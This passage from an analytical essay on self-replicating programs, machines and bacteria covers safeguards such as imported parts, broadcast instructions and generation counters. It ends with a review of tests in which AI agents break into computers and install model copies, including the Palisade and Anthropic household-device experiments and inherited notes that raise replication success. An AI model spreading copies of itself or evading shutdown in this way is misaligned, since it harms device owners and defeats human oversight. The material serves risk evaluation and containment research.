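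Bontchev largely accepts Cohen's point about updates. He describes a company with thousands of PCs that all need the latest anti-virus program, which changes about once a month. Technicians updating the PCs one by one would have to start again before they finished. So the anti-virus package checks each PC when its user logs in, offers to copy the new version onto it, and keeps the PC off the network if the user refuses. This package is a virus under Cohen's definition, and Bontchev considers it the most successful helpful one.

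The agreement depends partly on how terms are defined. Bontchev and Spafford both complain that Cohen's definition is so broad that it covers compilers, which translate source code into programs a computer can run. The anti-virus package copies itself from a server to the PCs, but the copies on the PCs don't have to copy themselves further, and Bontchev says the package can leave out the code for doing so. If it does, each of those copies has an R of zero. The package reaches thousands of computers because a central server keeps making copies. Cohen is right that such software spreads copies of itself, but its success is not evidence that programs that spread from one computer to the next without central control would be useful.

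Cohen also claimed that "anything a Turing machine can compute, a virus can evolve", as Dibbell quotes him. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, so Cohen was claiming that viruses can in principle carry out any computation. This is a reply to people who think viruses can't do useful work, but it isn't a reason to prefer viruses to ordinary programs, which can do the same.

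SETI@home was a fairer test of his argument about unused capacity. The University of California, Berkeley, launched the project in 1999, using volunteers' idle computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. Millions of people took part. They installed the program themselves, and a central system sent it pieces of the problem, so the program did not have to copy itself from one computer to the next.

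Repair is a better argument for copying. An ordinary supervising program can restart the parts of a service that fail, but something else has to restart the supervisor if it fails. Shoch and Hupp's alarm clock solved this by letting any segment replace any other, so it did not depend on a particular computer. An organisation that owns all the computers can get much the same result with several supervisors that monitor each other. Copying is hardest to replace when nobody is in charge of the computers, or when the system is meant to run without anyone in charge.

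### Servers that pay for their successors

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, September 2026) presents a design for a network of rented servers that distributes freely licensed videos without a human operator. A person has to start only the first server. Each server has its own Bitcoin wallet. Twice a day, it follows fixed rules to either extend its lease, pay for a new server and copy itself there, or, if it is about to run out of money, send the remainder to a richer server and expire. The use of fixed rules distinguishes these servers from the AI agents that researchers have tested for the ability to copy AI models.

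Dogariu and Pouwelse built the software and ran it in a simulation on a single workstation. Isolated compartments stood in for servers, the currency was a private test version of Bitcoin, and the software rented more compartments from a simulated server market. The software was the same as for real use, except for changes that sped up time so that a simulated day took about 22 seconds. Dogariu and Pouwelse report two runs.

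| | Without income | With income |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | €10,000 | €1,000 |
| Length in simulated days | 153 | 510 |
| New servers | 33 | 268 |
| Expired servers | 33 | 190 |
| Servers running at once | up to 33 | mostly 40 to 80 |
| Why the run ended | the money ran out | the workstation crashed |

In the run without income, copying did not increase the total service that the money paid for. A server costs about €3.27 a day, so €10,000 pays for about 3,060 days of rent. A single server could have run for more than eight years on that money, but the population spent it in five months on 33 servers that lasted 93 days on average.

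The run with income can't show whether such a network would earn enough to cover its costs, because the simulation supplied the income. Since about half the payments were lost in the overloaded test currency system, the simulation paid out up to ten times the rent, and the servers still received several times what they needed. The paper concludes that the network can sustain itself if its income covers the rent, but nobody has yet shown that users would pay enough. Storing a terabyte would cost them about €241 a month, roughly ten times the price of ordinary commercial storage.

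The servers also evolved, but only one number in the program changed between generations. This number, called caution, set how much money a server had to keep in reserve after paying for a successor, and each new server inherited a slightly changed version of it. In the later part of the run, the less cautious half of the servers produced about 50% more successors per day while there was income, and they did not die faster when income stopped. Dogariu and Pouwelse therefore conclude that selection favoured less cautious servers.

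That tendency would be unwelcome in a real population, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from one run with plentiful income and short pauses, and the most cautious servers also increased their share of the population, to 43% by day 450. Selection for recklessness is plausible when money is plentiful, for the same reason that fast copiers took over in Tierra, but more runs are needed to establish it.

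Everything beyond the simulation is a proposal, including a live network, a way of charging users, and a system for letting users add their own videos. The paper describes the design as the first self-replicating program of its kind to acquire physical equipment on a commercial market, but in the two runs it reports, the program rented no servers on a real market and no one paid real money.

If somebody launched the network as designed, it could still be stopped. Every server regularly fetches new code from one public repository and runs it, so whoever controls the repository could shut down all the servers with a single update. An attacker who gained control of the repository could also take over all the servers, which is Bontchev's worry about misuse on a larger scale. The servers all come from one company, which could refuse to rent more or to renew the leases.

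Users could stop paying, but this would work slowly. In the run without income, the last new server appeared within 25 days and the last old one expired on day 153. In the other run, the simulation cut off income whenever the number of servers reached 60, because the workstation could not handle many more. The number usually kept rising to between 70 and 83 before it fell. Anyone trying to control such a network through its money would have to act well before it reached an unacceptable size.

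A person could rent and renew the same servers with an ordinary program that doesn't copy itself. But that person could be sued, pressured or arrested, and Dogariu and Pouwelse say that the network's real value is to keep material available despite demands to take it down. Bontchev's objection fails in this case because a program that depends on an operator can't provide a service that runs without one. This independence is also dangerous, because the network will resist justified demands to shut down as well as unjustified ones.

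Dogariu and Pouwelse want users to vote on changes to the network's code, so that no single person controls the repository. They also suggest renting servers from a second company. Both changes would make the network more reliable but leave even fewer people able to shut it down alone.

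## Self-replicating robots and factories that depend on human supply

A program can copy itself onto any computer that will run it, but a machine that builds copies of itself also needs metal, energy and working parts. People who control one of those supplies can control how many copies it makes. But engineers have mostly wanted such machines for places where supplies are expensive or unavailable.

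### Moore's artificial plants

Von Neumann also imagined a physical version of his self-copying pattern, a robot in a stockroom that assembles ready-made parts into another robot. The mathematician Edward Moore thought nobody would build it, because it would be useful only as a demonstration. In *Artificial Living Plants*, Moore (1956) proposed a machine that would make its own parts from natural materials. On a seashore, it could take magnesium from the water and silicon from the sand, and refine them using solar energy. People would then harvest the machines for their materials, as they harvest mahogany trees.

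Moore judged designs by how fast a population of machines would double. He considered doubling in six months or a year very successful, but machines that grew no faster than money in a bank would be a poor investment. He wanted them small or thin, because a machine collects sunlight in proportion to its area but needs energy to build a copy in proportion to its mass. A machine twice as long, wide and high collects four times as much sunlight but needs eight times as much energy to build a copy, so copying takes twice as long.

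At one doubling a year, a single machine would have more than a billion descendants after 30 years. People would have to harvest half the machines every year to keep the population constant. Moore realised that the machines would soon fill the oceans and continents if people let them. He suggested that they migrate like lemmings to harvesting sites, and called for international controls on where they could reproduce.

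Moore also thought it safer, at least at first, for the machines to copy themselves exactly. Exact copying would protect their output as well. One of his examples is a machine that extracts gold from seawater and casts it into ingots, which the machine itself doesn't need. A mutant that stopped making ingots could spend the energy on copying itself, and its descendants would take over, much as short programs did in Tierra.

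### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory that would reproduce on the Moon. The plan, published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), starts with a 100-ton "seed" that uses only local materials. Robots would mine the soil around it, chemical plants would extract the useful elements, and other machines would turn these into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells.

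The team assumed that a seed could make 100 tons of its own components in a working year, after a year of setup. The team's growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because solar-powered machines would be idle during the lunar night.

| Doublings | Factories | Total mass | Calendar years since landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 tons | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 tons | 22 |
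| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 105 million tons | 42 |

NASA would have to launch only the first 100 tons, roughly what four Apollo missions could carry to the Moon. But the growth wouldn't stop by itself at a convenient size. The team calculated that about three billion seeds would cover the whole lunar surface, which would take only about 65 years at this rate.

People would have decades to react, though, and could hardly overlook the factories. The design lets people override the controls at any time. A follow-up study, *Management and control of self-replicating systems*, describes three levels of control: autonomous, external and intelligent. A factory designed for lunar soil would also be unlikely to work on Earth. Isolating the factory would not defeat its purpose, because its work is on the Moon. Eiben and colleagues feared that isolation would defeat the purpose of robots meant to live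 among people.

### Grey goo

The engineer K. Eric Drexler worried about much smaller and faster replicators. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he imagined a machine that builds things molecule by molecule and can copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, one machine would become more than 68 billion. In less than two days, the machines would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of raw materials first.

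In Drexler's example, the machines float in a bottle of special chemicals, so they stop when the chemicals run out. His more alarming case was a replicator that could live on ordinary plants and animals. He argued that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. He called this danger "grey goo" to convey that something could be superior at reproducing without being of any value to people, though the replicators need not be grey or gooey.

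The argument requires a machine that can find materials and energy almost anywhere, copy itself quickly, and resist attempts to destroy it. Nobody has built anything close to this. In 2000 Robert Freitas, who had co-edited the NASA report, published a quantitative analysis of the danger. He concluded that runaway machines would probably starve, overheat, or grow slowly enough for people to respond. His analysis makes rapid destruction less plausible, but slow growth is reassuring only if people notice it and have countermeasures ready.

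By 2004 Drexler wished he had never used the term, which he thought had frightened the public and hindered research on nanotechnology that didn't involve self-replication. That year he and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argues that manufacturers don't need free-living replicators. Such a machine would have to carry everything it needed to find materials, process them and copy itself, which would make it needlessly complicated and inefficient for manufacturing.

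Drexler had described an alternative in 1992, a desktop factory in which specialised machines stay in fixed places and conveyor belts carry parts between them. People could use one factory to make another, so production could still grow exponentially. But none of the machines inside could work on its own, and the factory would stop if people stopped supplying it.

This is a good answer to the fear that ordinary manufacturing would produce grey goo by accident. It doesn't stop somebody from building a free-living replicator on purpose, for instance as a weapon, and Drexler considers arms control the more important problem.

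### Parts the machine cannot make

Experimenters have built machines that do part of the job of copying themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes one that Matt Moses developed between 1999 and 2001 as a graduate student at the University of New Mexico. He built it from plastic blocks he had cast, and it could perform the movements needed to assemble a duplicate but could not make the blocks.

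The RepRap project designs 3D printers that print many of the parts for more printers. RepRap's *Vitamin* page lists the parts the printers can't make, including motors, microchips, wiring and the power supply. Engineers call such parts "vitamins", after the nutrients that animals need but can't produce.

A vitamin, a part that machines need but can't make, limits how many copies they can produce. If each copy needs one special chip and people deliver 50 chips, the machines can make at most 50 more copies, however much metal and sunlight they have. This works only if the machines can't get chips elsewhere. Shops sell the parts a RepRap printer can't make, so those parts don't limit how many printers people can build, but they do prevent the printers from multiplying without people.

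Vitamins can also save money. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to supply all the elements in a copy of itself. A design using 18 elements would need 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, while a factory using the same mix of materials as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms. But 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory would supply more than 90% of the materials in the designs the team compared. The team suggested that importing the last 5% to 10% from Earth might be cheaper than making the factory fully self-sufficient.

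Relying on human-supplied parts is useful only up to a point. To show how trivial replication can become, the NASA team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. Copying is worth most when the inputs are cheap, and Freitas and Merkle point out that robots that are 99.99% complete might be expensive to supply.

### Instructions from outside

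A machine can also depend on people for information. In what Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, a central computer holds the plans and sends instructions to many simple building machines. Each machine carries out instructions as they arrive and stores no plans, so copying stops when the broadcast stops, even if the machines are surrounded by suitable materials.

Freitas and Merkle compare this with a living cell. The nucleus sends out instructions as messenger RNA, and as many as ten million ribosomes follow them to make proteins. A ribosome doesn't contain the plan for another ribosome. The building machines don't carry their own plans either, so they can be smaller and simpler than machines that do, and people can quickly switch them to a different product.

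Freitas and Merkle consider the arrangement "inherently safe" because the building machines can't work autonomously. That dependence stops a machine that has lost contact with its operators, but anyone who can imitate the broadcast can still direct the machines, much as Tierra's hyper-parasites directed the processors of ordinary parasites. The machines should therefore accept only instructions whose source they can verify, and the central computer also needs protection.

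### Limits on generations and errors

Another safeguard is to limit how many times a line of machines can reproduce. In one of the NASA team's plans, each factory builds three copies and then switches to making products. After three generations there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories. Limiting each factory to three copies would not be enough to stop the growth, because the reproduction number, R, would still be 3. The total stays at 40 only if the last 27 factories build no copies.

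A counter could limit how many generations of copies a self-replicating machine produces. The first machine starts at three, each copy starts one lower than its parent, and a machine at zero can't copy itself. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* reports that Alex Ellery, a space robotics researcher at Carleton University in Ottawa, has proposed biologically inspired controls that cap the number of replication cycles.

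But a mutation could disable the counter, much as Askenazi's organisms lost their self-destruct routine. A limit on generations therefore needs a second safeguard that keeps copies from inheriting errors.

One such safeguard is to encrypt the machine's plans so that a single wrong bit in a copy turns a large part of the decoded plan into nonsense, and the copy doesn't work. Ray did the reverse in Tierra, whose language tolerates mutations. Some encryption methods are unsuitable because one wrong bit in the encrypted plan causes only one wrong bit in the decoded plan, which might still work. A machine could also calculate a checksum from the plan and build only if it is correct. Neither method stops a person who has the key, or who can replace the checking hardware, from changing the plan deliberately.

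### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, collected many of these safeguards in a set of guidelines. It developed them during and after a February 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, whose participants included Drexler and Merkle. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) is the sixth draft.

The guidelines' central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the guidelines, list the design rules that support it. Machines should depend on an artificial fuel or on "vitamins" that don't exist in nature, or need a broadcast to copy themselves. Designers should encrypt the plans, build in termination dates, and make the machines leave traceable records. The guidelines discourage evolution within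 manufacturing systems, and mutation anywhere outside a sealed laboratory.

The guidelines also separate products from the technology used to make them. People should generally have free access to things that replicators make, but only developers who accept the guidelines should have access to the manufacturing technology. A medical device, for example, doesn't need to copy itself inside a patient if a factory can make as many as the doctors want.

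The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", but added that people could relax them later. Their greater weakness is that developers can ignore them. The guidelines propose putting developers who ignore them at a disadvantage, for instance in insurance costs and access to patents, but this would hardly deter someone building a weapon. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safety standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines, among other things. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

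### Bacteria that need an artificial nutrient

Nobody has tested these safeguards on a population of free-living machines, but biologists have tested one on bacteria. An early version used gut bacteria that could not make thymidine, a building block of DNA. According to Freitas and Merkle, the bacteria lived in the gut, where thymidine is available, and died within 72 hours outside it. But thymidine occurs naturally, so such bacteria might find some outside the gut.

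In 2015 two teams made bacteria that depend on a nutrient not found in nature. Both used a strain of *Escherichia coli* in which researchers had replaced every copy of one three-letter stop signal in the genome with a different one. The teams made the unused signal code for an artificial amino acid that people have to supply, then inserted that signal into genes the bacteria need to survive. Without the amino acid, the cells can't make working versions of the proteins those genes encode.

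The escape frequency is the share of cells that grow without the nutrient. The US National Institutes of Health recommends keeping it below one in 100 million. Mandell and colleagues, in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, redesigned essential enzymes to depend on the artificial amino acid. Their best strains produced no detectable escapees in tests that could have detected about two per trillion cells, a rate more than 4,000 times below the recommended limit.

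In *Recoded organisms engineered to depend on synthetic amino acids*, Rovner and colleagues put the codon for a synthetic amino acid into 22 essential genes in various combinations. Their best strain had it in three. They grew about 100 billion cells for 7 days on solid medium or 20 days in liquid and found none that could grow without the amino acid.

These are excellent results, but a frequency too low to detect isn't necessarily zero. A litre of dense culture can contain about a trillion bacteria. At the official limit, 10,000 of them could escape. At Mandell and colleagues' detection limit, about two could, and a 10,000-litre industrial tank could contain about 20,000 escapees. An escapee would still have to survive among wild bacteria, so its R could well be below 1.

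Using several essential genes helps because each one needs a separate mutation to repair it. If each repair had a one-in-a-million chance, three independent repairs would have a chance of one in a million trillion. But a single mutation can sometimes restore all the affected proteins at once, by giving the cell a molecule that reads the new word as an ordinary amino acid. Rovner and colleagues deleted some of the genes that could mutate in this way.

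### What carries over to machines

The lesson about shared weaknesses also applies to machines. Needing three kinds of imported chip doesn't make a factory three times as safe as needing one if all three kinds are kept in the same warehouse. A "vitamin" (a part the factory can't make itself), instructions broadcast from outside and a counter that limits the number of generations are more independent of each other, unless the same password controls all three.

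The escape frequencies don't apply to machines, because they measure how often bacteria get around a dependence, chiefly by mutation. A machine with encrypted plans might almost never have a mutation that works. There would also be far fewer lunar factories than bacteria. If each of a million factories had a one in 100 million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 1%. Populations of Drexler's molecular machines would be closer in size to those of bacteria, or larger.

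People may want to make these machines independent of human supply, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with the bacteria. A factory owner who has to keep buying chips from one supplier has a good reason to design a factory that makes its own. Biologists can measure how often a trillion cells escape in a few weeks, but there is no comparable test of how often an owner or a competitor will do this over several decades.

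Dependence is also harder to enforce on software. The Tierra server is a kind of vitamin for Tierra's organisms, but anyone can copy it. Each stolen chip can equip only one machine, whereas one stolen program or password can serve any number of digital organisms. A closer equivalent to a broadcast is a service that a program must contact every time it copies itself, and that the service's keepers can switch off. The seedbox servers depend on their shared code repository in a similar way.

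### The price of dependence

A growing population of replicators soon needs a large quantity of imports. If 5% of each 100-ton lunar factory came from Earth, every copy would need 5 tons of imports. Starting from one factory, the first ten doublings would require about 5,100 tons, and twenty would require about 5.2 million. If rockets delivered only 100 tons a year, the Moon could gain at most 20 factories a year, however many it already had. Growth would no longer be exponential, which would make the factories easier to control but remove much of the reason for using replicators.

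Keepers can reduce this burden by choosing a light part that is very hard to make. If each factory needed one kilogram of special chips, a million factories would need about 1,000 tons. The factories would depend on people just as much as before. Keepers would have to avoid sending large stocks in advance, because a stock of 10,000 sets of chips would allow 10,000 more copies even if deliveries stopped.

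Some designers want to eliminate imports. Freitas and Merkle quote a later proposal for a lunar factory whose feasibility depends on copying itself using only what the lunar surface provides. *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls near-total self-sufficiency in matter, energy and information the most critical issue for self-replication. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) estimates how much equipment people would have to send to the Moon before its industry could sustain itself and expand. These goals make sense for space industry, but each step towards them leaves people with fewer supplies they could withhold.

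Replicators in space are easier to supply with information than with parts, since a radio signal weighs nothing. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech Part 3* suggests that people on Earth could keep all the plans for the solar system's replicators and broadcast them as needed. A signal reaches the Moon in just over a second and Mars in 3 to 22 minutes, so this seems workable if the machines can handle routine tasks between messages.

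Relying on human supply becomes impractical for probes to other stars, which the NASA team listed among the possible uses of replicators. A probe at the nearest star would wait more than eight years for a reply from Earth, and deliveries of parts would take far longer. Its designers would have to put the plans on board and let it make every part from local materials. They could still include a generation counter and error checks, but if those failed, nobody would be close enough to withhold anything the probe needed.

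## What tests of self-copying AI agents have measured

Researchers have also tested whether AI agents can copy themselves. An AI agent is a language model with tools for carrying out tasks over many steps. Unlike a lunar factory, an agent doesn't need chips sent to it if it can find a computer that already has them. But that computer has to be big enough to run the agent's model, and much of the dispute about these tests is about size.

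### How agents differ from digital organisms

A Tierran organism copies itself by running a loop that works in only one environment. An AI agent told to copy itself instead plans the steps, tries them, reads the error messages and tries something else, as it would when installing any other program. It may therefore succeed on an unfamiliar machine where an ordinary worm would fail.

Agents are also much larger than Tierra's organisms. Tierra's ancestor has 80 five-bit instructions, or 50 bytes. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. That is more than 20 billion times the size of the ancestor.

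Computers normally copy such files exactly, so the copies don't vary and selection can't favor some over others. Agents can pass on notes that differ from copy to copy, and Anthropic has tried this in a laboratory. But nobody has yet shown agents in the wild inheriting such differences and leaving more or fewer copies because of them, so the agents in these tests are replicators but not yet digital organisms.

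Some agents could copy themselves without copying the model they use. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that OpenClaw and similar agents consist of about 50 kilobytes of text files that tell a model how to behave. Such an agent could copy these files to another machine and keep using a model that runs elsewhere. It would depend on whoever runs the model, much as Freitas and Merkle's building machines depend on a broadcast.

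### From copying files to breaking in

In March 2025, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The group connected each of 32 models to the same software for operating a computer, told each system to replicate itself, and gave it no further help. The systems did not have to break into anything. Eleven of the 32 replicated themselves, including some built on models with only 14 billion parameters.

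The group tested each system ten times and reset the computers before each trial. Ten trials are enough to find systems that copy themselves often, but a system that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten.

A copy that runs once may not go on to copy itself. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) therefore also tests whether replication persists and works in different computing environments. It combines the results into an "R-score", which is unrelated to the reproduction number, R.

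The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests the skills needed for self-replication separately. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, describes 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's files, installing copies on other computers, and keeping them running. The tests take place in a sandbox, with outside services such as payment processors simulated where possible. Black and colleagues found that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly.

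UK AISI reports that success on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Failing an essential component is good evidence that a model can't replicate, but passing the components separately is weaker evidence that it can. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of succeeding in each of the four areas, it would succeed in all four about 13% of the time. Retrying failed steps would improve its chances.

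Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole job in May 2026. The researchers gave models software for running commands, put them on a controlled network and told them to break into another computer and install a copy there. They had deliberately left weaknesses in the target computers. The website Corsummit gives these success rates:

| Model running the agent | What it installed | Success rate |
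|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | a Qwen model | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | a Qwen model | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (Alibaba) | itself | 6–19% |

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish these models' files, so their agents had no files of their own to copy. The agents instead installed Qwen, an open-weight model whose files anyone can copy and run. Once Claude has installed Qwen on a machine, Qwen has to make the next copy, so the 81% applies only to the first step.

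In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India after a single instruction, according to The Slop News. The team stopped the experiment after three steps, with the last copy still running. If the agent had one attempt at each step, with a 33% chance of success, it would complete all three in about 4% of runs. The run therefore shows that a chain of copies is possible, but not that it is likely.

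Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved, thought this was probably the first time a model had broken into a server to copy itself there. But Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that he compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. He also said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. As far as he knew, nobody had released malware in the wild that copies its own language model.

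Palisade's researchers reply that the trend matters more than the current limits, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The trend is steep. Live in the Future reports that Anthropic's flagship model of a year earlier succeeded only about 6% of the time. But a higher score against planted weaknesses doesn't show how many real computers have similar ones, or reduce the size of the files a model must copy.

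Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 467* that in another test, an agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time, and copied itself in 88% of cases with help from ready-made tools. Multiplying the three rates gives about 37%. Breaking in had the lowest success rate, even in a test environment.

### Anthropic's experiments with household devices

Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest that small models may be only months away from being able to replicate without large computers, on household devices such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes. Anthropic published their post, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, on 12 October.

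The first test was whether a small model could get a language model running on different kinds of hardware. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine. Tom's Hardware lists Apple computers, servers, specialised AI chips and a PC with a high-end graphics card among them. Most of these are far more powerful than anything in an oven, so the result is better evidence of adaptability than of an ability to run on kitchen appliances.

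For the second experiment, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 Android TV boxes at about $55 each. No single box could hold Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, so they split the model across all 15, with each box passing its output to the next. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 18 words a minute at roughly three quarters of an English word per token. If an agent had to write 50,000 tokens to make a copy (an invented figure), the writing alone would take about a day and a half. The copy would also need another 15 boxes. The post's estimate that such a population would take days to double therefore seems reasonable.

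The third experiment tested replication on simulated Android devices instead of the TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman set up eight of them on a private, firewalled network in Google's cloud, with an agent on one. They left the devices open, without a password, so the agent did not have to break in. The Russian article *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) explains that they left out the break-in because earlier work had already shown that small models could do it.

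GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. Five trials are too few to establish a reliable rate, and the 95% confidence interval for reaching all eight runs from about 28% to 99%. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) notes the post's own description of the result as an "upper bound on real-world success".

None of the other open-weight models in the experiment completed the whole process unless GLM-5.2 directed it. They could ask a larger model for help but didn't do so effectively. Zhou and Freeman report that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the steps separately but make mistakes when combining them.

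GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself, though. It ran on a separate server, because the simulated devices couldn't hold it, and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each one. Each TV box has 4 gigabytes of memory, so storing GLM-5.2 would take more than 250 of them, even if they had no other software. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator on household devices would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off, but the system they tested did have one, the server running GLM-5.2.

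The researchers partly anticipate this objection. The Indian Express quotes their view that a real AI worm might be a swarm of different models on different hardware, not one model copying itself everywhere. In such a swarm, a few large models could direct many small ones, but the computers running the large models would be the obvious ones to disconnect.

### Notes for the next generation

Zhou and Freeman also let copies leave notes for their successors about what had worked and what had failed. With these notes, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. The article compares this to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

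This is the closest any of these tests comes to the evolution of digital organisms. The model's files stayed the same, but its descendants inherited useful information and performed better. A population can improve in this way without selection, because a copy can learn from a predecessor's failure as well as from its success. To demonstrate selection, an experiment would have to show that lineages with better notes left more copies than competing lineages with worse notes.

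The improvement could still make a replicator more dangerous. If the same gain applied to the whole copying process, the chance of success would be 1.87 times as high. A population with an R of 0.6 would then have an R of about 1.1, enough to keep growing. This increase would happen within a few generations, without needing a lucky mutation. But notes that help in a laboratory might be wrong on other machines, and a copy that relied on them would waste its attempts.

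### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They say small replicators that carry their own model files may be possible soon after that.

Some news reports merged the two predictions. For example, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, in The Straits Times, says that small models will be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. The post predicts only that they will reach the level at which GLM-5.2 passed a simplified test.

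That would still be a large step. A model with 30 billion parameters, about one twenty-fifth the size of GLM-5.2, would have to reach the same level in less than three months. It would also have to run on the devices it had taken over, which may be very slow.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that within a year or sooner AI could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of computers that somebody controls without their owners' consent. The experiments don't support a claim on that scale. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that the more than two million devices infected by Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet, would together have only about as much computing power as 40 specialised AI chips. Such a botnet could do a lot of damage by flooding websites with traffic, but it would have little computing power compared with a data centre.

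### Replies to the post

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", as Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports. He said that running a small model on cheap TVs was not a security crisis.

His criticism applies more to the publicity than to the experiments, whose simplifications the post acknowledges. But someone who reads only the opening could easily think a model had spread from one TV box to another, which did not happen.

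Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, made a similar objection. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) quotes him saying that the work was interesting engineering but not evidence that AI worms can spread through the real world. The article adds that the alarming version of the story combines two separate experiments. In one, a model ran on cheap devices, and in the other, an agent spread through a network, but no model did both.

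Both companies have commercial interests. Shwartz Ziv works for a competitor of Anthropic. Freedom Bunker suspects that the post helps build a case for restricting powerful open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, although Amodei has said that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open-weight models. These interests are a good reason for other researchers to repeat the experiments, though they don't change what happened in them.

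After several months of incidents, including the breaches Anthropic disclosed in July, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought it reasonable to consider a scenario in which AI models spread by themselves. But she cautioned against treating it as a prediction. She said nobody yet knows how likely it is, and that the probability is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because a worm that can improvise and doesn't depend on a central service might be difficult to contain.

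At the end of October, Bonifacic (2026) wrote in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* that the threat is less novel than it seems. The copying isn't new, but an agent can also work out what to do on a device its programmer never considered. The Brain virus declined when people stopped starting their computers from floppy disks, but a capable agent might have found another way to spread.

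### Which parts of R the tests measured

The tests mainly measured success, one of the three terms of R (with attempts and removal), usually under conditions that made success easier. The Fudan group and Anthropic did not test whether agents could break into computers, and Palisade used target computers that had known weaknesses.

Suppose one computer in 1,000 has a weakness like those in Palisade's test, each copy tries 100 computers a day, and people remove 5% of the copies daily. All three numbers are invented. An agent that succeeds on 33% of the weak computers would have an R of 0.66, and one that succeeds on 81% would have an R of 1.62. Only the second could start an outbreak. But if people removed half the copies each day, its R would be only 0.16. A test that measures only success on weak computers therefore can't show whether an agent could start an outbreak.

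Anthropic's test on a network of eight devices could not measure R either, because growth had to stop when the agent ran out of devices and nobody was trying to remove the copies. Zhou and Freeman estimated that a future replicator's population would take days to double, but they did not observe a population growing at that rate.

Their estimate can still be compared with a real clean-up. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that isolating infected networks removed 92% of Mirai, a botnet of household devices, in 14 days, a removal rate of about 0.18 per day. A population that would double every three days without removals makes about 0.23 new copies per existing copy per day, so its R would be about 1.3 during such a clean-up, and it would keep growing. If it doubled every five days, R would be about 0.8, and it would die out.

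Internet providers can do this only after detecting the infection, and Zhou and Freeman expect AI botnets to adapt to defences. Manufacturers can also make devices harder to break into, for instance by eliminating default passwords, which Britain already bans.

O'Reilly's objection about conspicuous transfers applies less to cheap household devices, since few people monitor the traffic of a TV box as closely as a company monitors its servers. But files of many gigabytes take time to move over a home connection, and most household devices have little room for them. Zhou and Freeman mention that a replicator could instead download the files again from a public site. The site's owner could notice the downloads or remove the files, so the replicator would depend on a source that people control.

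### Copying and general ability

These tests are some of the best evidence for the argument that useful and dangerous abilities overlap. Nobody is known to have trained these models specifically to replicate, yet newer and more capable models were usually better at it. Installing software, diagnosing errors and continuing after a failure are useful skills for managing a company's computers, and they are most of what an agent needs to install a copy of itself.

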